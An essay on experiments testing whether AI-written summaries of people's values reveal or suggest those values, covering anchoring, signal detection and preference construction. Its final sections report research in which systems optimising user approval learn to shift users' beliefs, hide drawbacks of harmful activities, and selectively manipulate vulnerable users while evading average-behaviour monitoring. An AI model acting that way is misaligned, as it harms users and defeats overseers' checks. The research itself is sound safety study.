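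A control group that never chooses does not solve the problem if analysts drop people whose choice contradicts their first ranking from the other group. Chen and Risen report that about 25 per cent of participants chose the item they had ranked lower, and that researchers excluded them from this comparison, but the control group still contained people who would have done the same.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although part of the result survives. They add that ratings of chosen items have also risen in experiments that should avoid the flaw Chen and Risen described, such as those in which people choose blindly. Choosing may therefore change preferences too.

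In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people with fixed preferences who made random errors in their ratings. Over 10,000 runs, chosen items still came out ahead in the second rating, and the gap was larger after difficult choices than after easy ones. Psychologists had expected that pattern if people change their preferences to feel better about a hard decision. Because the simulation produced it with fixed preferences, finding it does not show that anyone's preferences changed.

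The same error can arise when analysts look only at inferences that people dispute. If a woman's rating disagrees with an accurate summary, she is more likely than usual to have given an untypical rating that day. Her next rating will tend to be closer to the summary even if she never reads it. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing everyone in the summary group with everyone in the no-feedback group, whatever they affirmed or disputed.

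### Sham and reversed summaries

People who read any statement about themselves might think harder and change their ratings. A sham summary tests whether the content matters, because it gives people the same experience with a different message.

Researchers can make a false summary in several ways, each with a drawback. Another participant's summary looks realistic, but some of it will be true of the reader by chance. A randomly generated summary may contradict itself. Reversing the reader's real summary makes it more likely to be false, but many people will reject it outright, so the experiment may underestimate the influence of a more plausible mistake.

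In the closest existing experiments, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) told people that an AI had assessed their moral values, but picked the assessment at random. In the second and third of three experiments, people first rated how important features such as race were in deciding who should receive a kidney. Some then read that they cared more about a patient's life expectancy than about the patient's number of dependents, and others read the opposite. A control group read no assessment.

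Everyone then made 20 choices between a patient with more years to live and one with more children to support. The table shows how often people favoured the patient with more years to live.

| Experiment and supposed source | No assessment | Told they favour life expectancy | Told they favour dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, AI | 45% | 56% | 40% |
| Second, AI, then asked if they agreed | 45% | 56% | 49% |
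| Third, AI | 40% | 45% | 42% |
| Third, "expert psychologists" | 40% | 60% | 42% |

When Chan and colleagues compared each group with the control group, only the psychologists' assessment about life expectancy made a clear difference. The two AI assessments about life expectancy in the second experiment had borderline effects, and no assessment about dependents had a detectable effect.

Comparing the two opposite assessments directly is a better test of whether content matters. For the AI assessments, the gaps are 16, 7 and 3 points, which average about 9 points in the direction of the assessment. Based on the results for people who answered the agreement question, individuals varied by about 36 points, so this average has a standard error of about 4. The random AI assessments therefore probably influenced choices, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

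The selection problem also appears among people who were asked whether they agreed with the assessment. Those told they favoured life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 69 per cent of the time if they agreed and 19 per cent if they disagreed. For those told they favoured dependents, the corresponding figures were 34 and 81 per cent. People might have followed an assessment they accepted and chosen against one they rejected. But people who already favoured life expectancy would tend to agree with the first assessment and reject the second, which would produce the same pattern even if the assessments had no influence. Chan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results.

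Their first experiment found no effect. People made ten choices, read a random assessment and then made the same choices again. The researchers suggest that people may have settled on a rule during the first ten choices, which is the risk of measuring anything beforehand. However, the assessment was also milder, telling people only that they cared "a lot" about one feature.

Chan and colleagues also excluded people who could not recall their assessment. The control group had no assessment to recall, so the exclusions may have left the other groups more attentive. Keeping everyone in the analysis would avoid this imbalance.

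### An anchoring index for displayed levels

When a summary shows a level on a scale, the experimenter can raise or lower it at random, as researchers did with predicted film ratings. The anchoring index is then the same ratio as the pull per star:

anchoring index = difference in average reports ÷ difference in values shown

In an invented example, people shown a score of 6 out of 7 for their concern for tradition then rate it 5.0 on average, and people shown a 2 rate it 3.4. The index is (5.0 − 3.4) ÷ (6 − 2), or 0.40, so each extra point shown raises people's own ratings by an average of 0.4 points.

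A no-feedback group shows whether high and low displays are equally influential. If this group averages 4.4, the pull per point is similar in both directions, about 0.38 upward and 0.42 downward.

Because the level each person sees is randomized, researchers can use the index to measure the suggestion effect without knowing anyone's true values. The level-adjustment interface that Wojtowicz and colleagues built would suit this test, since it already highlights one of five levels and the software could sometimes highlight the level above or below instead. The index can't show whether people changed their view of tradition or only their idea of what a 5 means.

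### Affirming and removing as signal detection

People who can only affirm or remove a sentence see no number that could sway their answers. Their answers depend on how well they can tell true inferences from false ones and on how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

Signal detection theory assumes that every inference feels more or less fitting to the reader. True inferences feel more fitting than sham ones on average, but some true ones feel wrong and some sham ones feel right. The reader affirms any inference whose fit passes her cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average fit of true and sham inferences. The *criterion*, written c, is how strict the cut-off is.

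d′ = z(share of true inferences affirmed) − z(share of sham inferences affirmed)

c = −½ × [z(share of true inferences affirmed) + z(share of sham inferences affirmed)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. It turns 50 per cent into 0, about 84 per cent into 1, and about 16 per cent into −1. If people affirm 78 per cent of true inferences and 60 per cent of sham ones, the z values are 0.77 and 0.25, so d′ is 0.52 and c is −0.51.

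A d′ of 0 would mean that people couldn't tell true inferences from sham ones. At a d′ of 0.52, someone who saw one of each side by side would pick the true one about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by guessing. A criterion of 0 means that people lean neither way, and a negative one means that they lean toward "yes". With the same sensitivity and no lean, people would affirm about 60 per cent of true inferences and 40 per cent of sham ones. The 78 per cent affirmation rate is therefore due in good part to their readiness to agree.

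These measures also show what goes wrong when a company softens an inference until nearly everyone accepts it. In the earlier invented example, 90 per cent of people who put privacy above family approval accepted the specific wording, as did 20 per cent of the others, which gives a d′ of 2.12. With the softened wording, 96 and 95 per cent accepted, which reduces d′ to 0.11. The criterion moves from −0.22 to −1.70, so nearly all of the extra acceptance comes from a greater readiness to say yes.

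Sham inferences that happen to be true make people look less perceptive than they are. If 30 per cent of the shams in the first example were true, and people affirmed those at the usual rate of 78 per cent, they must have affirmed only 52 per cent of the false ones, and their real d′ would be about 0.71. Asking participants' friends which shams fit would help an analyst correct for this.

People with high sensitivity can still be influenced. Someone may correctly remove "You value tradition" and still rate tradition slightly higher afterwards because the sentence made her think about it. An experiment therefore needs both the affirm/remove responses and a rating from every participant.

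### Writing before and choosing afterwards

If participants write freely about themselves before they see any AI inference about their values, researchers can check whether the summary only gave them a new word. Suppose a woman writes about cooking her grandmother's dishes and later agrees with the inference "You value tradition". If she uses the word "tradition" the next time she describes herself, she has picked up a word for something she had already mentioned, but her values may not have changed. The people who compare the two texts should not know which summary she saw.

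People leave out much of what they care about, so a value's absence from the first text is weak evidence that the person didn't hold it. People in the no-feedback group will leave things out too, so the two groups can be compared. If values named in the summary appear in later texts more often among people who saw it, seeing the summary probably caused the difference, either by reminding people of those values or by suggesting them.

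Later choices provide a test that does not depend on words or rating scales. The experimenter can ask people to choose between a village wedding and a registry office wedding without mentioning tradition or showing the summary again. A summary that changes ratings of tradition but not these choices may have changed only how people understand the word. Or it may have changed a value that is too weak to decide those choices, so the experiment should include some choices between options that people find almost equally appealing.

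### Demand effects

Participants often guess what an experiment is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. These demand effects can make a summary look influential when people are only being cooperative. A sham summary doesn't remove them, because people who believe the researchers want agreement will agree with a false summary too.

Chan and colleagues told participants who received assessments from "expert psychologists" that psychologists would use their choices to develop a test, while participants who received AI assessments read that their choices would train an AI. The results for the psychologist group may therefore reflect greater trust in the assessment, or a wish to help the experts whose test had just produced it.

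Experimenters can limit the uncertainty by deliberately creating demand and measuring its effect. In an invented example, people who see a summary rate tradition at 5.2 and people who see nothing rate it at 4.6, a difference of 0.6. The experimenter tells some people in each group that the team expects high ratings and others that it expects low ones. These hints shift ratings by 0.2 points in the direction the team said it expected.

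If participants' own guesses raised the summary group's ratings by 0.2 points and lowered the other group's by 0.2, the summary's real effect would be 5.0 − 4.8, or 0.2 points. If their guesses shifted the ratings by the same amounts in the opposite directions, the real effect would be 1.0. These bounds hold if open hints affect people at least as much as their own guesses do, which is plausible but not certain.

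Experimenters can also reduce demand effects by collecting later choices in a separate survey with a different look, or by using choices that require participants to give something up, such as money for a donation. Asking participants what they thought the study was about also helps, but excluding those who guessed correctly would bring back the selection problem.

### What should count as the truth

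Researchers can calculate the anchoring index without knowing what a person actually values, but they need a standard for that to claim that a summary led to discovery. The obvious standards are what people said before the summary, what they chose, and what they conclude after reflection. Earlier statements may contain the mistake that the summary corrects, and the summary may influence people's reflection. Choices made before the summary look safer because it could not have influenced them, but analysts still have to decide which value each choice expressed.

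Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show how much that decision matters. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual and informative. The same people then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. If people know what they want, those who rate a quality highest should give answers more credit for having it than other people do.

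The researchers first measured each answer's qualities from its text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words to measure "factual and informative". On these measures, people's stated priorities made almost no difference to the scores they gave (0.08 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation increase in the priority and the quality). The researchers then measured the qualities using other participants' opinions of the model that had written each answer. The difference rose to 0.93 points, which was very unlikely to be due to chance.

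People probably meant something by "informative" that the word counts missed, so an analyst with only the counts might wrongly conclude that people didn't know what they wanted. The same could happen with value summaries. A man who says he values tradition may seem to contradict himself if software labels his choices untraditional by a definition he doesn't share. Before using choices as the standard, researchers should ask other participants which options they see as traditional.

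The evidence for this explanation is not conclusive. Chen and colleagues point out that opinions averaged over many people are also more reliable than a single count, and that people tended to like a model for all of the qualities if they liked it for one. But the priorities matched the right qualities better than the wrong ones, so a general liking for good models can't explain the whole result.

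Longer answers generally earned higher scores, though the survey had not mentioned length. Length raised scores less among people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations, but people's priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this difference. This is a reason to let people write freely, since a fixed list can omit something that strongly affects their choices.

The study also shows that a short record may reveal little about one person. People differed consistently in how much credit they gave to an answer's length and several other features. But when the researchers split each person's conversations (a median of six) in half and estimated these preferences from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. When a general model predicted which answer people would score higher, adding personal information improved its predictions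 by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model improved them by 1.11 points.

If an AI's summary of someone's values is based on little data, it might fit that person hardly better than a summary of a stranger's values would. If both summaries then changed people's ratings equally, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that people can't recognise an accurate summary of their own values. The experimenter should first check that people's own summaries predict their choices better than strangers' summaries do.

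### Why a lasting change may still be a suggestion

Suggestions can have lasting effects, so checking whether a change lasts cannot reliably separate discovery from suggestion. False feedback about political opinions, for example, still had an effect a week later. A false description may also become true. A woman who reads that she values tradition might start going to more family ceremonies and grow fond of them. A year later the description would fit her, although it was wrong when she read it.

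Changes in people's answers are hard to interpret even when they haven't seen a summary. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the participants with the most stable answers relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out which features mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped considering the others. The paper concludes that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommends asking people for their reasons.

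A discovery can also fade, because people forget what they have learned about themselves. Researchers can learn more by comparing how long the effects of accurate and inaccurate summaries last. If ratings stay close to the accurate summaries but drift away from the inaccurate ones, people are probably checking what they read against something they already know or feel.

### A recommended experiment

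One experiment with three groups and three sessions can combine most of these controls. In the first session, everyone writes freely about what matters to them, scores each of ten values out of 7, and makes 40 everyday choices. Software writes a summary of each person's values from 20 of their choices, picked at random, and the researchers keep the other 20 to test the summary's accuracy.

A week later, a random third of the participants see no summary, another third see their summary as the software wrote it, and the rest see a version in which the software has moved each value's level up or down by 2 points at random, as far as the scale allows. Everyone then rates the ten values again. A month later, everyone takes a survey with a different look, in which they make new choices that don't mention any value by name and then do another piece of free writing. With 400 people per group, the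 experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and using the early ratings would raise that chance.

The anchoring index, estimated from the altered summaries, predicts how far suggestion alone would move the ratings of people who saw accurate summaries. Suppose the index is 0.25 and the levels in the accurate summaries differ from people's first ratings by an average of 2 points. Suggestion should then move ratings by 0.5 points. If ratings move 0.8 points further toward the summary than they do in the no-feedback group, suggestion leaves 0.3 points unexplained.

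Discovery could explain the remaining change, but accurate statements may also be more persuasive because they sound plausible. The 20 choices that the software never used can help distinguish these explanations. If people recognise the truth, their answers should change most on values where those choices support the summary and least where the summary is wrong, whereas merely agreeing with the summary should change their answers about equally in both cases.

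| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Ratings follow the altered levels, but later choices do not | The display changed how people used the scale or the word |
| Ratings and later choices both follow the altered levels | The suggestion changed what guides people's choices |
| Altered levels have no pull, and accurate summaries move ratings where the unused choices support them | Discovery |
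| Altered levels have some pull, but accurate summaries move ratings further where the unused choices support them | Both discovery and suggestion |
| Both summary groups change in the same way, whatever levels they saw | Thinking about their values changed people's answers |
| All three groups change alike | Any effect of the summary was too small to detect |

### The ethics of showing people false summaries

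This experiment would leave a third of its participants with a false description of their values for a month. Chan and colleagues told their participants at the end of the session that their assessments had been random. Waiting a month to tell people is more troubling, because before they learn the truth they might act on the description or find their own reasons to believe it.

Researchers can reduce the risk by asking people to agree in advance to receive some inaccurate information, and by leaving out religion, sexuality and other subjects where a false statement could do serious harm. Afterwards they should show people which levels they altered, give them their real summaries and ask for one more rating to check whether the effect has gone. A company should not run such a test on customers who have not agreed to it. Withholding a summary from some of them is easier to justify because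 it misleads nobody.

An experimenter can also avoid false statements. Summaries based on few choices are imprecise, so the software could write two for each person, each from a random half of her choices, and show her one of them at random. Both would be unaltered estimates that differ by chance, so the differences between them could replace the deliberate alterations in the anchoring index. But unaltered estimates usually differ by less than altered ones. If they differ by 2 points on average instead of 4, the experiment needs four times as many people to measure the pull equally well.

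## Whether a changed answer is an error, and what a system learns from it

An experiment can show that a summary changed someone's answer without showing that the new answer is wrong. According to one argument, it can't be wrong:

1. People construct their preferences when someone asks about them.
2. Nothing can distort a preference that did not exist beforehand.
3. So a summary can only help people form preferences.

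If this is right, a woman who would have rated tradition at 4 without a summary but rates it at 6 after seeing one has simply made up her mind.

### Constructed or discovered

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from experiments with gambles, which the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one, at a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average.

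People chose the safer bet and the riskier bet about equally often. But when they stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they asked more for the riskier one 88 per cent of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone with a fixed ranking of the bets would rank them the same way whether choosing between them or pricing them.

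Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money at stake. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections to the gambling results, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but they still found reversals in their own experiments.

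The same thing happens with questions closer to people's values. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41 per cent reversed their preference between the two questions. An observer who had asked only one of the questions would have wrongly predicted those people's answers to the other.

However, Slovic claims only that people often construct preferences, particularly when the options are complex or unfamiliar. Plott later defended a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024) that, on this view, everyone has coherent preferences, but biases can affect their choices in unfamiliar tasks. The view also holds that, with enough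 practice and incentive, their choices come to reflect the preferences they had all along. If this view is right, a summary could distort what someone reports.

The evidence for Plott's hypothesis is mixed. Slovic cites two studies in which repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets. Sugden and several colleagues found that other anomalies often persisted after people had practised with real money at stake. Penalties may teach people to be consistent without revealing which of their two rankings was the real one. And hardly anyone gets this kind of training in their values, because people don't lose money when they overrate a value such as tradition.

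The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took a position between the two in emails to Sugden in 2015. He thought people often feel that some of their answers, such as those they give when they are calm and have time to think, express their "true self" better than others. But on some questions they have no such feeling. For example, people who discover that they answered differently depending on whether a problem described lives saved or lives lost may be unable to say which answer is theirs. Sugden doubts that people have a true self at all, and suspects that their judgments about it also depend on context.

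Kahneman's account fits values well because it allows a person to have settled views on some questions but not others. On this account, the first premise is true of only some values.

### Vague but not empty

The second premise fails even for some values that people have never put into words. Suppose a woman has never thought about how much tradition matters to her. She cooks her grandmother's dishes every New Year, has skipped two family christenings without regret, and would refuse to marry someone her parents had picked. She could honestly rate tradition at 3, 4 or 5 out of 7, but a 1 would be inconsistent with the cooking, and a 7 with the skipped christenings and her attitude to marriage.

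A summary that moves her from 3 to 5 has made a vague value more precise, but one that moves her to 7 has distorted her answer, even though she had no exact rating in mind beforehand. The argument leaves out this possibility because it rests on the assumption that a preference is either complete or absent.

A summary can also mislead someone who has no existing view to distort. Suppose the system tells her she refused to share her data in 14 of 20 choices, when she refused in only 6, and she concludes that she values privacy. She has based this new value on a falsehood, and she might well abandon it if she learned the real number.

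So even if people construct their preferences, whoever helps them can do it badly. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view that if doctors help construct patients' preferences by explaining the options, their job becomes harder and riskier, because they must do it consciously and without dominating the patient. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also accepts that people construct preferences through interaction, but argues that satisfying those preferences doesn't show whether an AI system respected people's agency or shaped what they came to want.

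### Putting a value into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *What is human agency?* (2012), argues that putting a value into words partly shapes it, but people can still do so more or less truthfully. In a companion essay, *Self-interpreting animals* (2012), he describes human beings as creatures who interpret themselves. *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* explains that, on Taylor's view, expressing an emotion may change how we understand ourselves and how we feel.

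For example, a man who has moved abroad feels uneasy whenever his parents phone. If he decides the feeling is guilt, he may start visiting more often, and the unease may become a sense of duty. If he decides it is resentment at their demands, he may stop answering. Either description would change the feeling. But "resentment" would still be a poor description if the unease had always disappeared when he was with them and returned when he left.

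This lets us judge a value summary without assuming that the person already had a fully formed value. A good description fits more of what he has done and felt than other descriptions do. But the wording may also change what he remembers. Once he has accepted the word "resentment", he may recall the quarrels more easily than the pleasant visits.

A system could reduce this problem by offering competing descriptions, such as "You value independence" and "You feel you owe your parents more of your time". The system would learn more about him from his choice between them than from a click on "affirm" under either one alone. His choice would still depend on which descriptions the system offered, so he should also be able to write his own.

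### Tests of a legitimate change

*Moral Change or Noise?* distinguishes "legitimate" changes in a person's preferences, which an AI system should learn from, and changes it might do better to ignore. Choices alone can't show whether someone has worked out what matters to her or has just grown tired, so a test of legitimacy has to consider how the change came about.

A person's knowing that something is influencing her isn't enough to make the influence legitimate, and it isn't always necessary. Requiring that knowledge would rule out secretly altered survey answers. But the students in the wine experiment knew that their starting prices came from their own social security numbers, and the numbers still affected what they offered to pay. And a woman may have picked up her love of opera from her father without noticing, which few people would call illegitimate.

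Being able to give reasons for the change seems a more demanding test, since it suggests that the person has thought about it, but it can mislead. People in choice blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. A widower who starts going to his late wife's church may be unable to explain why, though the change may matter more to him than any he could defend. Reasons are better evidence when they refer to something that the person can check and that the summary did not supply.

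A third possibility is to ask whether the person would later endorse the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling content and endorsing a change that would have horrified her at the start.

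Later regret can be just as misleading. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. He becomes one with his assistant's encouragement and finds that he hates it. He now rejects the change, although the assistant helped him do what he most wanted.

The last test is whether the person could as easily have changed her answer in the other direction. It would rule out a page with a large "affirm" button and a tiny link for objections. But someone who would move just as far toward any summary, true or false, passes the test even though her change is due entirely to suggestion. Someone who sees an accurate record of her donations and decides that she is less generous than she thought fails it, because the evidence supported a change in only one direction.

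We should want people to be equally free to agree or disagree with a summary, and their answers to depend on whether it is true. Experimenters can use sham summaries to check whether answers depend on the truth, but only if people already have a view for the summary to get right or wrong. If a woman has no view on tradition, the most a company can do is give her accurate information about her choices, make it easy to disagree and let her change her mind later.

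### Why approval can reward influence

A changed answer has further consequences if a system learns from it. Standard methods for training AI systems assume that one fixed reward function describes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues instead let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. If the system earns whatever approval the person gives at each step, its total reward is

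R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Here a₀ is the system's first action and θ₀ is the person's state of mind when the system takes it.

In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him one, but doing so also turns him into a believer, who gives it 100 points for each one after that. Over three steps the system earns −100 + 100 + 100, for a total of 100 points, more than it would get by leaving him alone. The original Bob did not want to see this material even if he became a believer, but his objection lowers the score only at the first step.

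Training favours whatever actions earn the most reward, and here those actions change Bob, so the system can change him without aiming to. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person would give more approval on average in the long run than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, then a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing the person, because the later gains eventually exceed any reward lost at first.

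Suppose a company rewards its system each time a user affirms an inference, and a user with unusual values removes many of the system's inferences. The system could earn more reward by describing her more accurately, by softening its statements until almost anyone would accept them, or by making her values more ordinary so that its usual inferences fit. The company would see the same rise in approval in all three cases.

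Scoring the system differently doesn't remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. These are five of the eight.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by changing her, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
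| The person as she would have developed without the system | The system can't help her improve on that, and some harmful influence can still pay |
| Every version of the person, each compared with having no system | The system may be able to do nothing at all |

The last objective is the most cautious. It allows the system to influence someone only if no possible version of that person would be worse off by their own standards, so in Bob's case the only option left is to do nothing. The third objective has another weakness. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that holds people to their past preferences will suit them less and less as society changes.

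Carroll and colleagues also consider making systems plan less far ahead. This would prevent forms of influence that take many steps or are rewarded only after a long time. But it would not prevent clickbait, which attracts attention at once and reduces trust later. A system that planned only one step ahead would not account for the lost trust.

### Training on simulated approval

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained a system on real people's approval of its value summaries and then measured whether those people's values changed. The closest evidence is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

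In the setting most like Bob's, users asked a chatbot whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot's later replies. During training, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful activity. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows that a system can learn to change what people do because the change improves its ratings.

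In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when such users made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, encouraging them while behaving normally with everyone else. A company that monitored only average behaviour could easily miss this. The manipulative models also often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

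Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The researchers designed the simulated users to be vulnerable, so the study shows that a system can learn through training to exploit a weakness in people's feedback, but not how many real people have that weakness. It also didn't measure lasting changes in values. Its results are still relevant to value summaries because many experiments have found a weakness of this kind in real people, who tend to accept false statements about themselves.

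### How small corrections could add up

A system that learns from people's answers could also make those answers more alike, even if it isn't rewarded for influencing people. When the system has little information about a person, a guess between her answers and the population average will often be more accurate than her answers alone. But if she changes her answers to be closer to that guess, and the system treats them as new evidence, its next guess will be closer to the average.

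Here is a toy example with invented numbers. The average rating of tradition is 4 out of 7, and one woman rates it at 7. Each summary lies halfway between her last report and the average, and she moves 30 per cent of the way toward each summary. Since 30 per cent of one half is 15 per cent, her distance from the average shrinks by 15 per cent a round:

distance after *n* rounds = starting distance × 0.85ⁿ

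| Round | Level in the summary | Her report afterwards | Share of starting distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 7.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 5.50 | 6.55 | 85% |
| 2 | 5.28 | 6.17 | 72% |
| 5 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 44% |
| 10 | 4.35 | 4.59 | 20% |

No single step changes her report by more than half a point. If everyone responded the same way, the average would stay at 4 while the differences between people shrank to a fifth of their original size. The system's predictions would also become more accurate, because people close to the average are easier to predict.

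The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that she never moves back toward her original answer. In the Swedish political experiments, about half the effect of false feedback had worn off after a week. If half the gap between her current report and her original 7 closed before each new summary, she would settle at about 6.6 and keep 87 per cent of her starting distance.

The other assumption is that the system uses only her latest report. If it always used her first report, every summary would put her at 5.5, and she would approach that value but never go below it. A company could therefore limit the drift by keeping a record of what people said before they saw any summary.

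Summaries could also push people apart. If each summary exaggerated a person's distance from the average by half, someone who began at 5 would reach 6 after five rounds. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies a mathematical model in which people's preferences move toward whatever a system recommends. In this model, algorithms that mostly recommended what already seemed to work could polarise people's preferences. So whether people become more alike depends on both what the system shows them and how easily it influences them.

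There is some evidence about the first half of this loop, in which a system acts on its picture of a person. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested AI agents that choose on people's behalf. In one study, a language model chose between pairs of pages for each of 1,000 Facebook users, who already followed both pages in each pair. Compared with random picks, an agent that knew nothing about the user chose more popular pages, which made the user's choices less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations. An agent with a profile of the user made them less distinctive by only 0.08 standard deviations.

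The second study compared agents' choices of films, books and podcasts with those of 348 people choosing from the same lists. The generic agent's choices were again much less distinctive than people's own. But the personalised agent exaggerated how unusual people were. Its choices were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than theirs, and slightly narrower on a measure of psychological variety. The toy example therefore resembles the generic agent more than the personalised one.

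The personalised agents in the second study worked from 20-line summaries that another model had written from each person's ChatGPT messages. The agents made the choices themselves, so the study can't show whether people's own tastes would have moved in the same direction. Matz and colleagues could test this by showing a random half of the participants their summaries and asking everyone to choose again from a new list.
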